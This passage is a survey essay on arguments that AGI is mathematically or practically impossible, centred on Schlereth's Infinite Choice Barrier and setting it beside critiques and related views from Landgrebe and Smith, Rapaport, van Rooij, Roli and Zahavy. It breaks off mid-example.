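# Whether Formal Limits on Semantic Closure and Open-World Inference Rule Out Transformer-Based AGI

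## What is claimed, and the ideas needed to follow it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical computer system with abilities about as broad as a person's, unlike programs that can only play chess or only predict the shapes of proteins. Most debate about AGI concerns when it might arrive and what would follow. A smaller number of writers argue that it is impossible, and since 2025 some have presented their arguments as mathematics.

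Max M. Schlereth, who publishes his papers on the philosophy archive PhilPapers, states the claim most plainly in *AGI Hits a Structural Wall*, a May 2025 post on the forum Hacker News (mmschlereth, 2025). He names three barriers. Semantic closure is the claim that an AI system cannot produce outputs whose meaning lies beyond its internal frame. Frame innovation is the claim that no system can compute a new cognitive structure from within the one it already has. Statistical breakdown in open worlds is the claim that inference from probabilities collapses where uncertainty is heavy-tailed. He argues that larger models and more training would not help, because the limits belong to algorithmic thinking as such. He concludes that an algorithmic AGI is impossible in the way that trisecting an arbitrary angle with ruler and compass is impossible, regardless of skill or effort. In a later restatement,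 Schlereth (2025) calls the limits "formal inevitabilities" and not merely engineering bottlenecks. The claim covers transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, simply because they are algorithms.

### Frames, programs and undecidable questions

Schlereth writes a frame as a pair (Σ, R), where Σ is a set of symbols and R is the rules for using them. In a young child's arithmetic, for example, Σ holds the ten digits, the plus sign and the equals sign, and R is column addition. The child can work out that 27 + 5 = 32 in this frame but can't write 5 − 27, because Σ has no minus sign. A child who learns about negative numbers has moved to a new frame (Σ′, R′), with a symbol and several rules that the old one lacked. Schlereth's own example is the step from Newton's physics, where time runs the same for everyone, to Einstein's, where it does not.

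*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) takes up a closely related question without assuming an answer. It asks whether a system can go beyond solving tasks inside a fixed frame and revise its own primitives, search space and criteria for success. Changing the criteria for success changes the frame, even if every symbol stays the same.

A function assigns exactly one output to each input. It is computable if some program accepts any input, always finishes, and returns the right output. "Is n a prime number?" gives a computable function, because a program can divide n by every smaller number from 2 upward and check whether any divides it evenly. The function is still computable even though the program may run for longer than the age of the universe when n is large. There can also be infinitely many possible inputs, as long as one finite program handles them all. These ideas date from the 1930s,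 and an essay on the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2023) used them in an informal proof sketch about AI two years before Schlereth's post.

A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no single program answers it correctly for every input. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, from a program's text and an input, whether the program will ever stop on that input. If a program H could always do this correctly, someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if P would stop and stopping if P would run forever. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly when it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

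Undecidability is a property of the whole infinite family of cases, so individual cases may still be easy. For example, a program consisting of a single print command clearly halts. Rice's theorem extends undecidability from halting to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

### Heavy tails and entropy

A probability distribution gives the possible outcomes together with their chances, and its tail is the part far from the typical values. Adult height has a light tail. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average, so one more person barely moves the average of a crowd. Wealth behaves differently, since one billionaire walking into a room can multiply the average many times over. The simplest model of such a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a value X exceeds x is

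P(X > x) = x^(−α), for x ≥ 1.

The exponent α is the tail index. With α = 1, one value in ten exceeds 10, one in a hundred exceeds 100 and one in a thousand exceeds 1,000. The mean works out at α/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and it is infinite when α is 1 or less, because the extreme values are large enough to outweigh their rarity. Someone who kept averaging a growing sample at α = 1 would see the average creep upward, roughly with the logarithm of the sample size, and never settle. Statistical breakdown is a claim about this range, α ≤ 1. (Some authors attach the exponent to the probability density instead, which makes it larger by one for the same distribution, so a threshold of 1 does not mean the same thing in every text.)

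Shannon entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures how uncertain an outcome is before it happens. The formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes, p is the probability of each, and the unit is the bit. (The Σ here is the ordinary summation sign and has nothing to do with the symbol set of a frame.) A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right. An infinite list of outcomes need not mean infinite entropy: the number of tosses until a fair coin first shows heads has no upper limit, yet its entropy is exactly 2 bits. For some other distributions the sum grows without bound, and Schlereth claims that this happens in heavy-tailed decision spaces.

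### What a transformer does

The transformer is a neural-network design from 2017 that underlies most current large language models (LLMs). It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For every token in the vocabulary the network computes a score z, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities by the rule

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

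Given the words "The capital of France is", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over all other tokens. A program picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These stay fixed after training. A conversation changes only the network's input, so whatever a model works out in one conversation is unavailable in the next unless someone puts it back into the text. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) reports that Hassabis lists continual learning among the things still missing for AGI. At present, models learn only every few months, when a developer carries out a new training run.

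### Three meanings of "semantic closure"

Schlereth calls a system semantically closed when it cannot express or create any concept beyond those its symbols already represent. The child with ten digits and a plus sign would be closed in this sense if adding could never lead to the idea of a negative number. The phrase had two other meanings before he used it.

The logician Alfred Tarski applied the idea of closure to languages. According to lecture notes from the University of Arizona, a language is semantically closed when it contains its own theory of truth, with "true" and "false" among its ordinary predicates. English is semantically closed, so it can form the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* traces the contradiction to self-reference, to the rule that a sentence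 A is true if and only if A, and to the classical assumption that every sentence is either true or false. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth* (1944), Tarski separated the object language, which people talk about, from the metalanguage they use to talk about it, and kept the word "true" in the metalanguage to avoid the contradiction.

Semantic closure is the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee's term for a loop in living cells, in which symbols specify the matter that interprets them. A stretch of DNA acts as a string of symbols because its sequence of bases stands for a sequence of amino acids. The string does nothing until molecules read it, and the cell builds those molecules from instructions in the same DNA. Pattee thought open-ended evolution depended on this loop.

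Results about one of these kinds of closure do not carry over to the others. Tarski proved that closed languages are inconsistent because they can express too much about themselves, so his proof does not support Schlereth's claim that closed systems are limited in the new concepts they can express. Pattee's loop is a feature of physical organisation. A program may well lack it, but that would not settle which concepts the program's symbols can express. Pattee also saw his kind of closure as a source of novelty, whereas Schlereth sees closure as a limit on it.

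### How strong a denial

Someone who says that machines will not reach AGI may mean that no algorithm can reach it, that transformers cannot, or that nobody has achieved it so far. Schlereth claims that no algorithm can. This claim covers programs that no one has written yet, so only a proof could establish it, and one working counterexample would refute it.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, denies that language models will lead to human-level AI, but he does not extend this to machines in general. In *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, The Decoder quotes him on the idea of reaching human-level AI by "tokenizing the world" through language models: "It's just not going to happen." In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, recommend world models,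 systems that predict how their surroundings will change, as a way to plan and take on new tasks.

Hassabis told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026), a claim only about the present. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this kind of claim. It divides human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and scores GPT-4, from 2023, at 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57%. Both models got 0% for storing new long-term memories. Such figures go out of date quickly. Four scholars at UC San Diego, however, hold that current language models already are AGI by reasonable standards, as Erika Johnson reports.

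If no algorithm can achieve AGI, then no transformer can, and so no transformer has done so yet. Neither implication holds in reverse. The claim that current LLMs will not reach AGI is much weaker than the claim that AGI is mathematically impossible, as Hacker News user aetherson pointed out when Schlereth, under the name ICBTheory, presented a later instalment of his theory in *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*.

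Some impossibility claims have conditions that place them between these levels. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) contains a theorem that a "fixed closed architecture" cannot by itself select and realise a history in which every step adds a distinction that cannot be compressed into what came before. The theorem is consistent with a fixed program generating open-ended complexity, and it does not rule out a system that builds successors to itself.

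### Which AGI

The debate also moves between two meanings of AGI. The first is human-level performance. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, while Hendrycks and colleagues set the bar at a well-educated adult. The second, far more demanding meaning is optimal performance on every problem. In chess, a system meets the human standard if it plays about as well as a person. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, loses to ordinary chess programs, and even those programs fall short of optimal play, which would mean never missing a forced win from any position.

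There is a well-known theoretical ceiling, and even it sits below optimality on every problem. The researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to measure the intelligence of an agent π by its average performance over all computable environments μ:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment, so simpler environments count for more. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI maximises this score by definition. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI is incomputable and that real systems can only approximate it from below. The score is an average, so even an agent with the highest possible score may do badly in particular environments.

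*The Relativity of AGI*, a 2026 paper, treats generality as relative to a stated distribution of tasks and a budget of resources. On that approach, the question "Is this system an AGI?" has no answer until someone specifies the tasks and the amount of computing power.

The ambiguity has already led to a public dispute between LeCun and Hassabis. LeCun called general intelligence a meaningless concept because, he argued, human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general from the inside. Hassabis replied, as The Decoder reports, that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". By "general" Hassabis meant an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people, with finite memory and attention, can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. They reject definitions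 based on human ability because that ability is not truly general, and definitions that cover every computable task because no system with finite resources could satisfy them.

Schlereth's argument uses both meanings of AGI. He introduces AGI as an algorithmic system that performs all cognitive tasks at or above human level, but his theorem concerns a policy, a rule for choosing answers, that must come within a set margin of the best answer on every problem in an infinite space. Readers noticed the difference early. In the discussion under ICBTheory's post, a commenter named pama wrote that AGI had never meant finding an optimal solution to everything, and that if it did, there would be many easy ways to prove it impossible. Another commenter, chrsw, took the opposite view, writing that "general" should mean general and that most people are thinking of artificial human intelligence, which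 should not be called AGI.

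## The argument for an Infinite Choice Barrier

Schlereth first presented his three barriers as separate theorems in *The Infinite Choice Barrier* (mmschlereth, 2025), which he posted on Hacker News on 15 May 2025 with a request for counterexamples. On 1 June he uploaded another paper, *AGI is Impossible*, which derives all three barriers as corollaries of a single theorem.

### The theorem

Let X be a space of problems that call for a decision, and let x be one of them. Φ(x) is the best answer to x, and π(x) is the answer that a policy π gives. Loss(π(x), Φ(x)) measures how far the policy's answer falls short of the best one. Schlereth's theorem is that for every ε > 0 there is some x in X with

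Loss(π(x), Φ(x)) ≥ ε.

For any margin of error ε, the policy will miss by at least ε on some problem. Because ε can be arbitrarily large, the loss must have no upper limit (a score that runs from 0 to 1 could never reach an ε of 2). The problem may differ for a different policy or margin. The theorem requires only one failure for each margin and gives no rate of failure. Schlereth relies on his examples to show that the failures occur in decisions people care about.

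Schlereth makes three assumptions. First, the policy is total and computable, so it is a program that answers every problem after a finite time. Second, the loss is "semantically non-trivial" in the sense of Rice's theorem, which means that it depends on what a policy computes and that some policies meet the standard while others miss it. Third, X is "irreducibly infinite", by which he means that it is not recursively enumerable, so no program could list all its members, even by running forever.

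Being infinite is not enough to meet this last condition. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but a program can list them by counting. The set of programs that never halt does meet the condition. A computer can list the programs that halt by running all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and writing down each one that halts. If another program could list the ones that never halt, running the two lists together would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

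Schlereth's proof sketch treats "π stays within ε of the best answer on every problem in X" as a non-trivial property of what a program computes. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide whether an arbitrary policy has this property. He concludes that no computable policy has it, but Rice's theorem alone only rules out a general method for checking policies and leaves open whether a policy with the property exists.

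In a later paper, Schlereth (2025) applies Rice's theorem to frames, arguing that a system cannot decide from the inside whether its frame is adequate. For example, a program that can represent only whole numbers and fractions will search forever for one whose square is 2, since no such fraction exists. A mathematician can prove that this particular search will fail, but Schlereth claims that no general test can determine when a system should give up on its frame and look for another, such as one with a new kind of number.

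He expects the barrier to appear in decision spaces with four features. The possible inputs are uncountably infinite, like the points on a line. The context of a problem depends on a further context, which depends on another, and so on. No computable rule determines when to stop deliberating. Some choices redefine what counts as success.

### The three corollaries

Schlereth illustrates semantic closure, the limit set by a system's finite symbol set Σ, with an AI that has learned only Newton's physics. This AI could predict eclipses and the paths of cannonballs, and more computing power would let it do so faster. But Schlereth argues that it would never arrive at relative time, the idea that two observers moving relative to each other can measure different intervals between the same events. Nothing in Σ represents relative time, and he sees no way to derive it from Newton's laws.

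In a Hacker News discussion, Schlereth imagined the young Einstein asking his physics teacher how moving at high speed would affect his apparent age compared with his older brother's. The teacher asks whether he has been drinking, which is a fair response because the question makes no sense within Newton's frame. Schlereth added that human logic could not derive relativity from Newton's physics either, and that people must reach new frames by some means other than inference.

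Under the frame innovation barrier, Schlereth says, a system working within a frame Ω = (Σ, R), with symbols Σ and rules R, cannot construct a frame Ω′ = (Σ′, R′) in which Σ′ ⊄ Σ or R′ ⊄ R, where ⊄ means "is not contained in". The system therefore cannot construct a frame that has even one new rule, even if every symbol is familiar.

He illustrates this with a failing media company. An optimiser that analyses the company as a publisher might try every combination of subscription prices, advertising rates and staff cuts without finding one that makes money. The solution lies in the company's real estate. The optimiser may well have data on the buildings, perhaps as one of the company's costs, but it is searching for ways to make publishing profitable. To find the solution, it would have to analyse the company as something other than a publisher. Schlereth describes such a system as computing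 endlessly inside its frame and never detecting that the answer lies elsewhere. He compares the missing step to what entrepreneurs do when they treat a loss as leverage, which changes the criterion of success.

In his longest example, which an aspiring AI engineer, mita, in *AGI is Impossible [Paper Summary]*, retells step by step, a wife asks, "Do you think I've gained weight?", and an AI has to choose the reply. It considers an honest answer based on biometric data, estimates how much that would hurt, and adjusts its setting for sincerity. But the right setting depends on the history of the relationship, so it recalculates. It considers dodging the question and analyses 10,000 successful dodges, but finds that success depends on tone of voice, facial expression, timing and earlier conversations. It considers an affectionate change of subject, but then needs to know whether the best reply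 serves sincerity, harmony or trust. Each factor brings in more factors, so the analysis becomes more detailed while moving further from an answer.

The AI in this example has enough information and computing power, but it lacks a rule for when to stop and a stable measure of what a good reply would be. Schlereth distinguishes between a conclusion, which an AI reaches through analysis, and a decision, which a person makes, possibly badly, when the analysis is incomplete. When a reader on Hacker News asked which AI had behaved this way, Schlereth replied that the example was a stylised composite representing a whole class of decisions, not a transcript.

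The statistical breakdown corollary concerns data whose outcomes follow p(x) ∼ x^(−α) with α ≤ 1. Schlereth gives both the mean and the variance as infinite in this case, and he argues that inference fails in principle and learning cannot converge. An investor in new companies could watch a hundred fail and learn little about the value of the next, if a single rare success can outweigh everything seen so far. Schlereth places social life, radical innovation and entrepreneurship in this category and considers them the areas where general intelligence is needed most.

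### Information that adds uncertainty

Later in June 2025, Schlereth presented an argument he calls "Information Opens, Entropy Rises", or IOpenER. Normally, information reduces uncertainty. If a lost key is equally likely to be in any of eight rooms, the entropy is 3 bits, and learning that it is in one of the four upstairs rooms reduces the entropy to 2 bits. Schlereth accepts this for situations in which the possible outcomes are limited and some are likelier than others. In those situations, enough input will resolve the uncertainty in a finite number of steps.

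Schlereth argues that a system becomes less certain the more it learns when its set of symbols is unstable and the probabilities are heavy-tailed, with α ≤ 1, because each new fact brings new possibilities. Suppose the AI facing the question about weight has eight equally likely interpretations, and then learns that the wife has just come back from seeing her sister. If this suggests eight more interpretations, all as likely as the first eight, the entropy rises from 3 bits to 4. Schlereth considers the divergence of entropy a provable result, not a metaphor, though the proof depends on how the entropy of a heavy-tailed distribution behaves and not on examples like this one.

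In the same online discussion, Schlereth suggested that the collapse begins at an entropy of about 20 bits, or roughly a million equally likely outcomes. He also considered two ways a system might escape it. The system could receive input from an oracle, a source of answers that no program can compute, but then the solution would come from outside the algorithm. It could also jump at random, but he considers chance nearly useless in a space of that size because the probability of landing on a meaningful new idea is tiny.

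He cited *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study that appeared a few days after his 1 June upload, as empirical support. By his account, it showed that reasoning models of the time, including Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, failed as problems became more complex, even with enough computation. He said he had not written IOpenER in response to the study and called the agreement between them striking.

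### Problems that cannot be compressed

Schlereth posted the next argument on 13 July 2025 under the name ICBTheory. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because it has no pattern to exploit and a program that prints it must contain nearly all of it.

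Compression matters to learning because a pattern that shortens the description of past cases can also predict new ones. Schlereth writes that "you can't generalize from what can't be compressed." Someone who has seen the first half of the alternating string can fill in the second half, but seeing the first half of the coin-toss record doesn't help predict the rest.

Incompressible strings are also typical, because there are too few short programs to describe most longer strings. Fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by even ten bits. ICBTheory makes the further claim that many real-world problems resemble the coin tosses. His examples are problems of social meaning, problems whose contexts diverge, and problems whose terms keep shifting in meaning. He argues that the shortest description of such a problem is the problem itself, and that no finite algorithm can learn it.

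Schlereth later added a result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin to the argument. For any consistent formal system with computable rules, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has Kolmogorov complexity greater than L, even though nearly all strings do. Schlereth infers that insights which go beyond a frame are "algorithmically unrecognizable". If this is right, generating ideas at random would not overcome the barrier either. A program might hit on relative time by luck, but it couldn't tell that idea from the useless ones.

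### Meanings that do not fit together

These arguments come from different branches of mathematics, and Schlereth then set out to unify them in a trilogy. The first part, *The Canary in the Algorithmic Coal Mine*, gives a conceptual diagnosis. The second is meant to supply the proof by combining the results from computability, information and complexity theory through sheaf theory, the mathematics of assembling local information into a whole.

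A sheaf attaches information to each region of a space. If pieces of information agree wherever their regions overlap, they must combine into exactly one piece that covers all the regions. A gluing failure occurs when the pieces agree on the overlaps but no such whole exists. M. C. Escher's staircase that climbs in a closed loop is a rough analogy. Each flight looks ordinary and joins the next one properly, but nobody could build the complete loop.

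Schlereth applies this to meaning. A word like "loyal" may have one clear sense in a family, another in a company and another in a country. Each sense may be compatible enough with the next, even though no single definition covers all three. Schlereth claims that in an irreducibly infinite decision space, it is mathematically necessary that some consistent local meanings fail to combine in this way. If so, an AI could interpret each situation correctly and still have no overall interpretation to act on. More local data would not help, because the local interpretations would already be correct.

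### Hallucination and autonomy

The third part of the trilogy, from late 2025, covers current AI systems. Schlereth models them as Probabilistic Bounded Semantic Systems (P-BoSS), which draw their answers by probability from a limited stock of meanings. A transformer fits this description because it always spreads its probabilities over the same vocabulary, whether or not that vocabulary and the training data suit the question.

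From this model, Schlereth derives what he calls the Inference Trilemma. He concludes from it that hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, are structural, because a bounded system that faces a fat-tailed domain with α ≤ 1 must produce them. Developers usually treat hallucinations as errors that better data and training will reduce. Schlereth also argues that methods that work by adjusting probabilities cannot remove them where entropy diverges. He linked the paper to industry talk at the time that gains from building larger models were levelling off.

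Schlereth's practical advice is milder than his titles. When a reader suggested that people might live with hallucinations because language models are helpful most of the time, he agreed and said that he did not consider AI useless. He distinguishes an "Island of Order", where errors are minor and easy to correct, from a "Fat-Tailed Ocean", where a single error may be irreversible. If a model invents a variable name, the programmer can fix it, but someone should think twice before taking a model's advice to tell the boss that his expertise has room for improvement. Schlereth thinks people can live with hallucinations only if they never let a system carry out decisions autonomously when an error may be irreversible. He considers autonomous AI in high-stakes domains mathematically unsafe.

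According to mita, *AGI is Impossible* also recommends restricting the definition of AGI to economic activity or particular domains, so that developers would aim for human-level performance within a practical range. A system could meet that definition without contradicting the theorem.

Schlereth makes no claim about consciousness and does not appeal to quantum physics or to anything special in the biology of the brain. He also rejects a comparison with the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no single optimiser performs best across all domains. He says that theorem is about how well different methods perform, while his own result is about problems that no algorithm can resolve. His wording varies in strength. The LessWrong version of his argument calls AGI "uncomputable" outright, whereas ICBTheory wrote in July that general intelligence is impossible "under certain epistemic conditions".

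### The standing of the work

Schlereth has published all of this himself. PhilPapers and its archive, PhilArchive, accept papers without peer review. He has publicised his papers mainly through posts on Hacker News. The post of 15 May 2025 received no comments, but those of June and July led to long discussions in which most replies were critical.

A shorter version of the argument, posted on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, carries a site notice citing the forum's rule against work that a language model has generated, heavily co-written or otherwise shaped. Its acknowledgements describe the critique as "co-constructed with algorithmic reasoners" and thank Wolfram, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-4 and CoqProver. A reader therefore can't assume that an expert has checked each step, although neither the notice nor the acknowledgements affect whether the argument is valid.

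Schlereth responds to doubts about rigour by using Coq, a proof assistant that checks whether each step of a formally written proof follows logically from the user's definitions and assumptions. In June 2025 he cited "Coq-style" proofs in an appendix to the IOpenER paper, and the second part of the trilogy also has a Coq appendix. His list of papers dated 15 May 2026 includes a separate formalization, PTAC v1.0, which he describes as machine-verified and has deposited on the research archive Zenodo, with the code on GitHub. A successful check shows that the conclusions follow from his definitions and assumptions, but leaves open whether those describe any actual AI system. The same list includes a fourth part of the series, also from 2026, on what he calls a General Cognitive Equation.

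## Related arguments that do not depend on that theorem

Other writers have concluded, without using Rice's theorem or heavy tails, that machines, or at least present ones, cannot reach general intelligence. A flaw in Schlereth's proof would not affect their arguments, which start from the complexity of the brain, the computing time that learning takes, the way organisms find uses for things, and the origin of scientific axioms.

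### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that AGI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. They say that AI applies mathematics to model what the human brain does, and that engineers could match human intelligence only by emulating the "human neurocognitive system" in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. But the brain is a complex system, and they argue that no mathematical model can predict how a complex system behaves. They conclude that nobody can build an AGI.

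Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends mainly on a claim about complex systems. They describe these systems as non-Markovian, meaning that their behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. A conversation is non-Markovian, for example, because the meaning of "fine" may depend on a quarrel ten minutes or ten years earlier. Snakes and ladders is Markovian because only a player's current square affects what can happen next. Complex systems are also non-ergodic, which means that averaging over time and space loses information about them.

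Language is Landgrebe and Smith's best example. They conclude that because speakers rely on shared knowledge and their intentions at the moment, there is no stable distribution from which a developer could sample adequate training material. They add that a rough model would not be good enough, because its results would diverge exponentially from reality. Even turbulence, which they count among the simplest complex systems, cannot be predicted exactly.

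The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport accepts much of this description but rejects the conclusion. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), he distinguishes the claim that mathematicians currently know no method for modelling complex systems from the stronger claim that no such method can exist. The conclusion requires the stronger claim. Landgrebe and Smith assert it and offer the halting problem as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean. But the proof about halting derives a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists, and Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. Instead, he finds a survey of known methods and an appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities against a future revolution in mathematics. He compares this to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

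Rapaport also denies that AGI requires emulation. To emulate a person, a machine would have to go through the same internal steps, but most AI researchers would settle for similar results, however the machine produced them. Human abilities vary, and a machine only has to fall within their range. People also act on incomplete models of the world, and Rapaport suggests that they have to, since a mind that tried to register everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

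If he is right, exponential drift matters much less. A weather simulation that starts with a tiny error will soon show rain on days that turn out dry, but its weather is still realistic. A machine could likewise hold a sensible conversation without predicting what any particular person would have said.

Landgrebe and Smith claimed in their book that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to a conversation as a whole. Rapaport pointed out in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond this way, although he denied that it understood what it was saying. He agrees with them that statistical learning may not lead to AGI by itself, but thinks that combining it with other methods could supply the missing abilities, such as reasoning and planning. He notes that nobody has shown those abilities to be uncomputable.

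### The time it takes to learn

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that even if human behaviour had a stable distribution and developers could sample from it as often as they liked, learning would still be intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows explosively with its size, whatever the method. For example, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n needs about a thousand steps when n is 10. When n is 100, a computer that performs a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years.

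In the learning task that van Rooij and colleagues define, a developer receives examples of situations paired with suitable human behaviour, and must find a program of limited size that chooses suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance. They present a proof that no efficient method can solve this problem in general, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Their claim is weaker than Schlereth's in one respect, because they allow that a program with human-like behaviour may exist and argue that it is hard to find from data.

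In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replies that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about how the data are distributed. A problem can be intractable in general because of a few very hard cases, and human behaviour may not be among them. Anyone repairing the proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and deal with inductive bias, a learning system's built-in preference for some patterns over others.

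Neural networks can learn to tell cats from dogs, even though no efficient method could learn every possible way of labelling photographs, most of which are arbitrary. They succeed because the cat and dog labels follow visible shapes and textures, and the networks' design makes such patterns easier to learn. Whether human behaviour as a whole can be learned in the same way is an open question, and a theorem about arbitrary distributions does not settle it.

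### Uses that nobody can list

A biological version of the impossibility claim is based on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an agent's surroundings present for its goals. A chair, for example, affords sitting, reaching a high shelf, wedging a door shut or lighting a fire. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, so no algorithm can deal with them. They say general intelligence depends on discovering new uses, and conclude that no system equivalent to a universal Turing machine, the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, can fully attain it, even inside a robot. They allow that such systems might acquire "quite impressive and general abilities".

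They illustrate the kind of thinking they mean with a riddle that gives a number for each of several groups of digits. Anyone who looks for an algebraic rule ends up with something complicated. The simple answer is to count the closed loops in the printed digits. An 8 has two loops, a 6 or a 9 has one, and a 1 has none. The solver has to look at the digits as shapes rather than quantities, which is close to what Schlereth calls a change of frame.

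Roli and colleagues trace the difference between organisms and machines to the way organisms maintain themselves. Enzymes, for example, control the chemical reactions that keep a cell going, and the cell makes the enzymes. Pattee's semantic closure is a similar loop. An organism that has to maintain itself has needs, so some things matter to it and it can have goals of its own. They describe an AI agent as an algorithm that turns inputs into outputs. Jaeger (2023) draws the same contrast in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*.

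Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) develop the idea in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. Before an organism can apply any rule, it has to pick out the few features of its situation that matter, and so turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one. They argue that no algorithm can fully capture this process. Jaeger has kept to this position. The notes to his July 2026 episode of the Brain Inspired podcast, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, describe the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between living organisms and AI.

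A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects to the claim that an AI agent's actions do not arise from the "historicity of internal organization". The commenter reads the phrase as an obscure way of saying "memory", which language models have in their weights and in the text of the current conversation. The objection succeeds against the phrase, but much of the contrast between AI and organisms remains. Although a model's weights record its past, the model does not build and repair them to stay in existence, as a cell does with its enzymes.

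The step from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find them" is weaker, because an algorithm does not need a list. A program can test any whole number for primality without storing the primes, and a program with a physics simulator could test whether a chair would hold a door shut even if nobody had listed "doorstop" as a use for a chair. Roli and colleagues would need to show that there are uses no such program can find, and the lack of a complete list does not show that.

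The program tests the chair only because someone gave it the goal of keeping a door shut. This is a serious objection under the definition of general intelligence that Roli and colleagues adopt, which includes setting and adjusting one's own goals. But a system could perform at human level on any task people set it without having goals of its own.

### Where axioms come from

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asks whether an AI with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented general relativity. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, answers that current language models could not. His argument uses three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished, and Peirce's own example was a bag of beans:

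- Deduction goes from a rule and a case to a result. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans came from the bag, so these beans are white.
- Induction goes from cases and results to a rule. These beans came from the bag and they are white, so all the beans in the bag are probably white.
- Abduction goes from a rule and a result to a case. All the beans in the bag are white, and these beans on the table are white, so perhaps they came from the bag.

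Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule to explain a surprising result as abduction, and he believes language models cannot do this.

He argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate whatever their mass. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and adding a planet was a simpler fix than replacing the theory of space and time. Much of the evidence for general relativity, including the bending of starlight, came only after Einstein had published the theory.

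Deduction could not have supplied the axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy thinks, however, that a modern language model could plausibly derive the rest if given Einstein's assumptions. Such a model might have saved Einstein time. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but abandoned them, because they wrongly believed the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law in weak gravity. They took two years to find the mistake, and Zahavy considers that sort of search well suited to machines.

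Zahavy thinks a language model could not have found the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor reaches them all at the same time, just as if they were falling under gravity. In Zahavy's view, Einstein was drawing on what weight and falling feel like, while a language model only has words about them. As a remedy, he proposes world models in which an AI can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable and observing what happens. He hopes this will turn Einstein's jump into "a reproducible algorithmic process". Schlereth, by contrast, uses Einstein to argue that no algorithm can leave its frame.

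In the main published reply, *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) disputes the need for sensation, arguing that some abduction needs only a representation that makes a hidden structure visible, such as a good diagram. He gives one example, from a technical review on 10 July 2026. The AI model Claude Fable 5 received a figure summarising a theory of gravitational-wave memory, the lasting distortion that a passing gravitational wave leaves behind. Its instructions were to search the web for similar-looking images and check their sources for ways to improve the theory, but nobody told it which field to search.

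The model noticed that one panel followed a drawing convention from cosmology. It then proposed that the mathematical structure at the centre of the theory was equivalent to one that astronomers use to map mass from slight distortions in the images of galaxies. The two structures do match in a checkable way. In both, a pattern on the sphere picks up a factor proportional to

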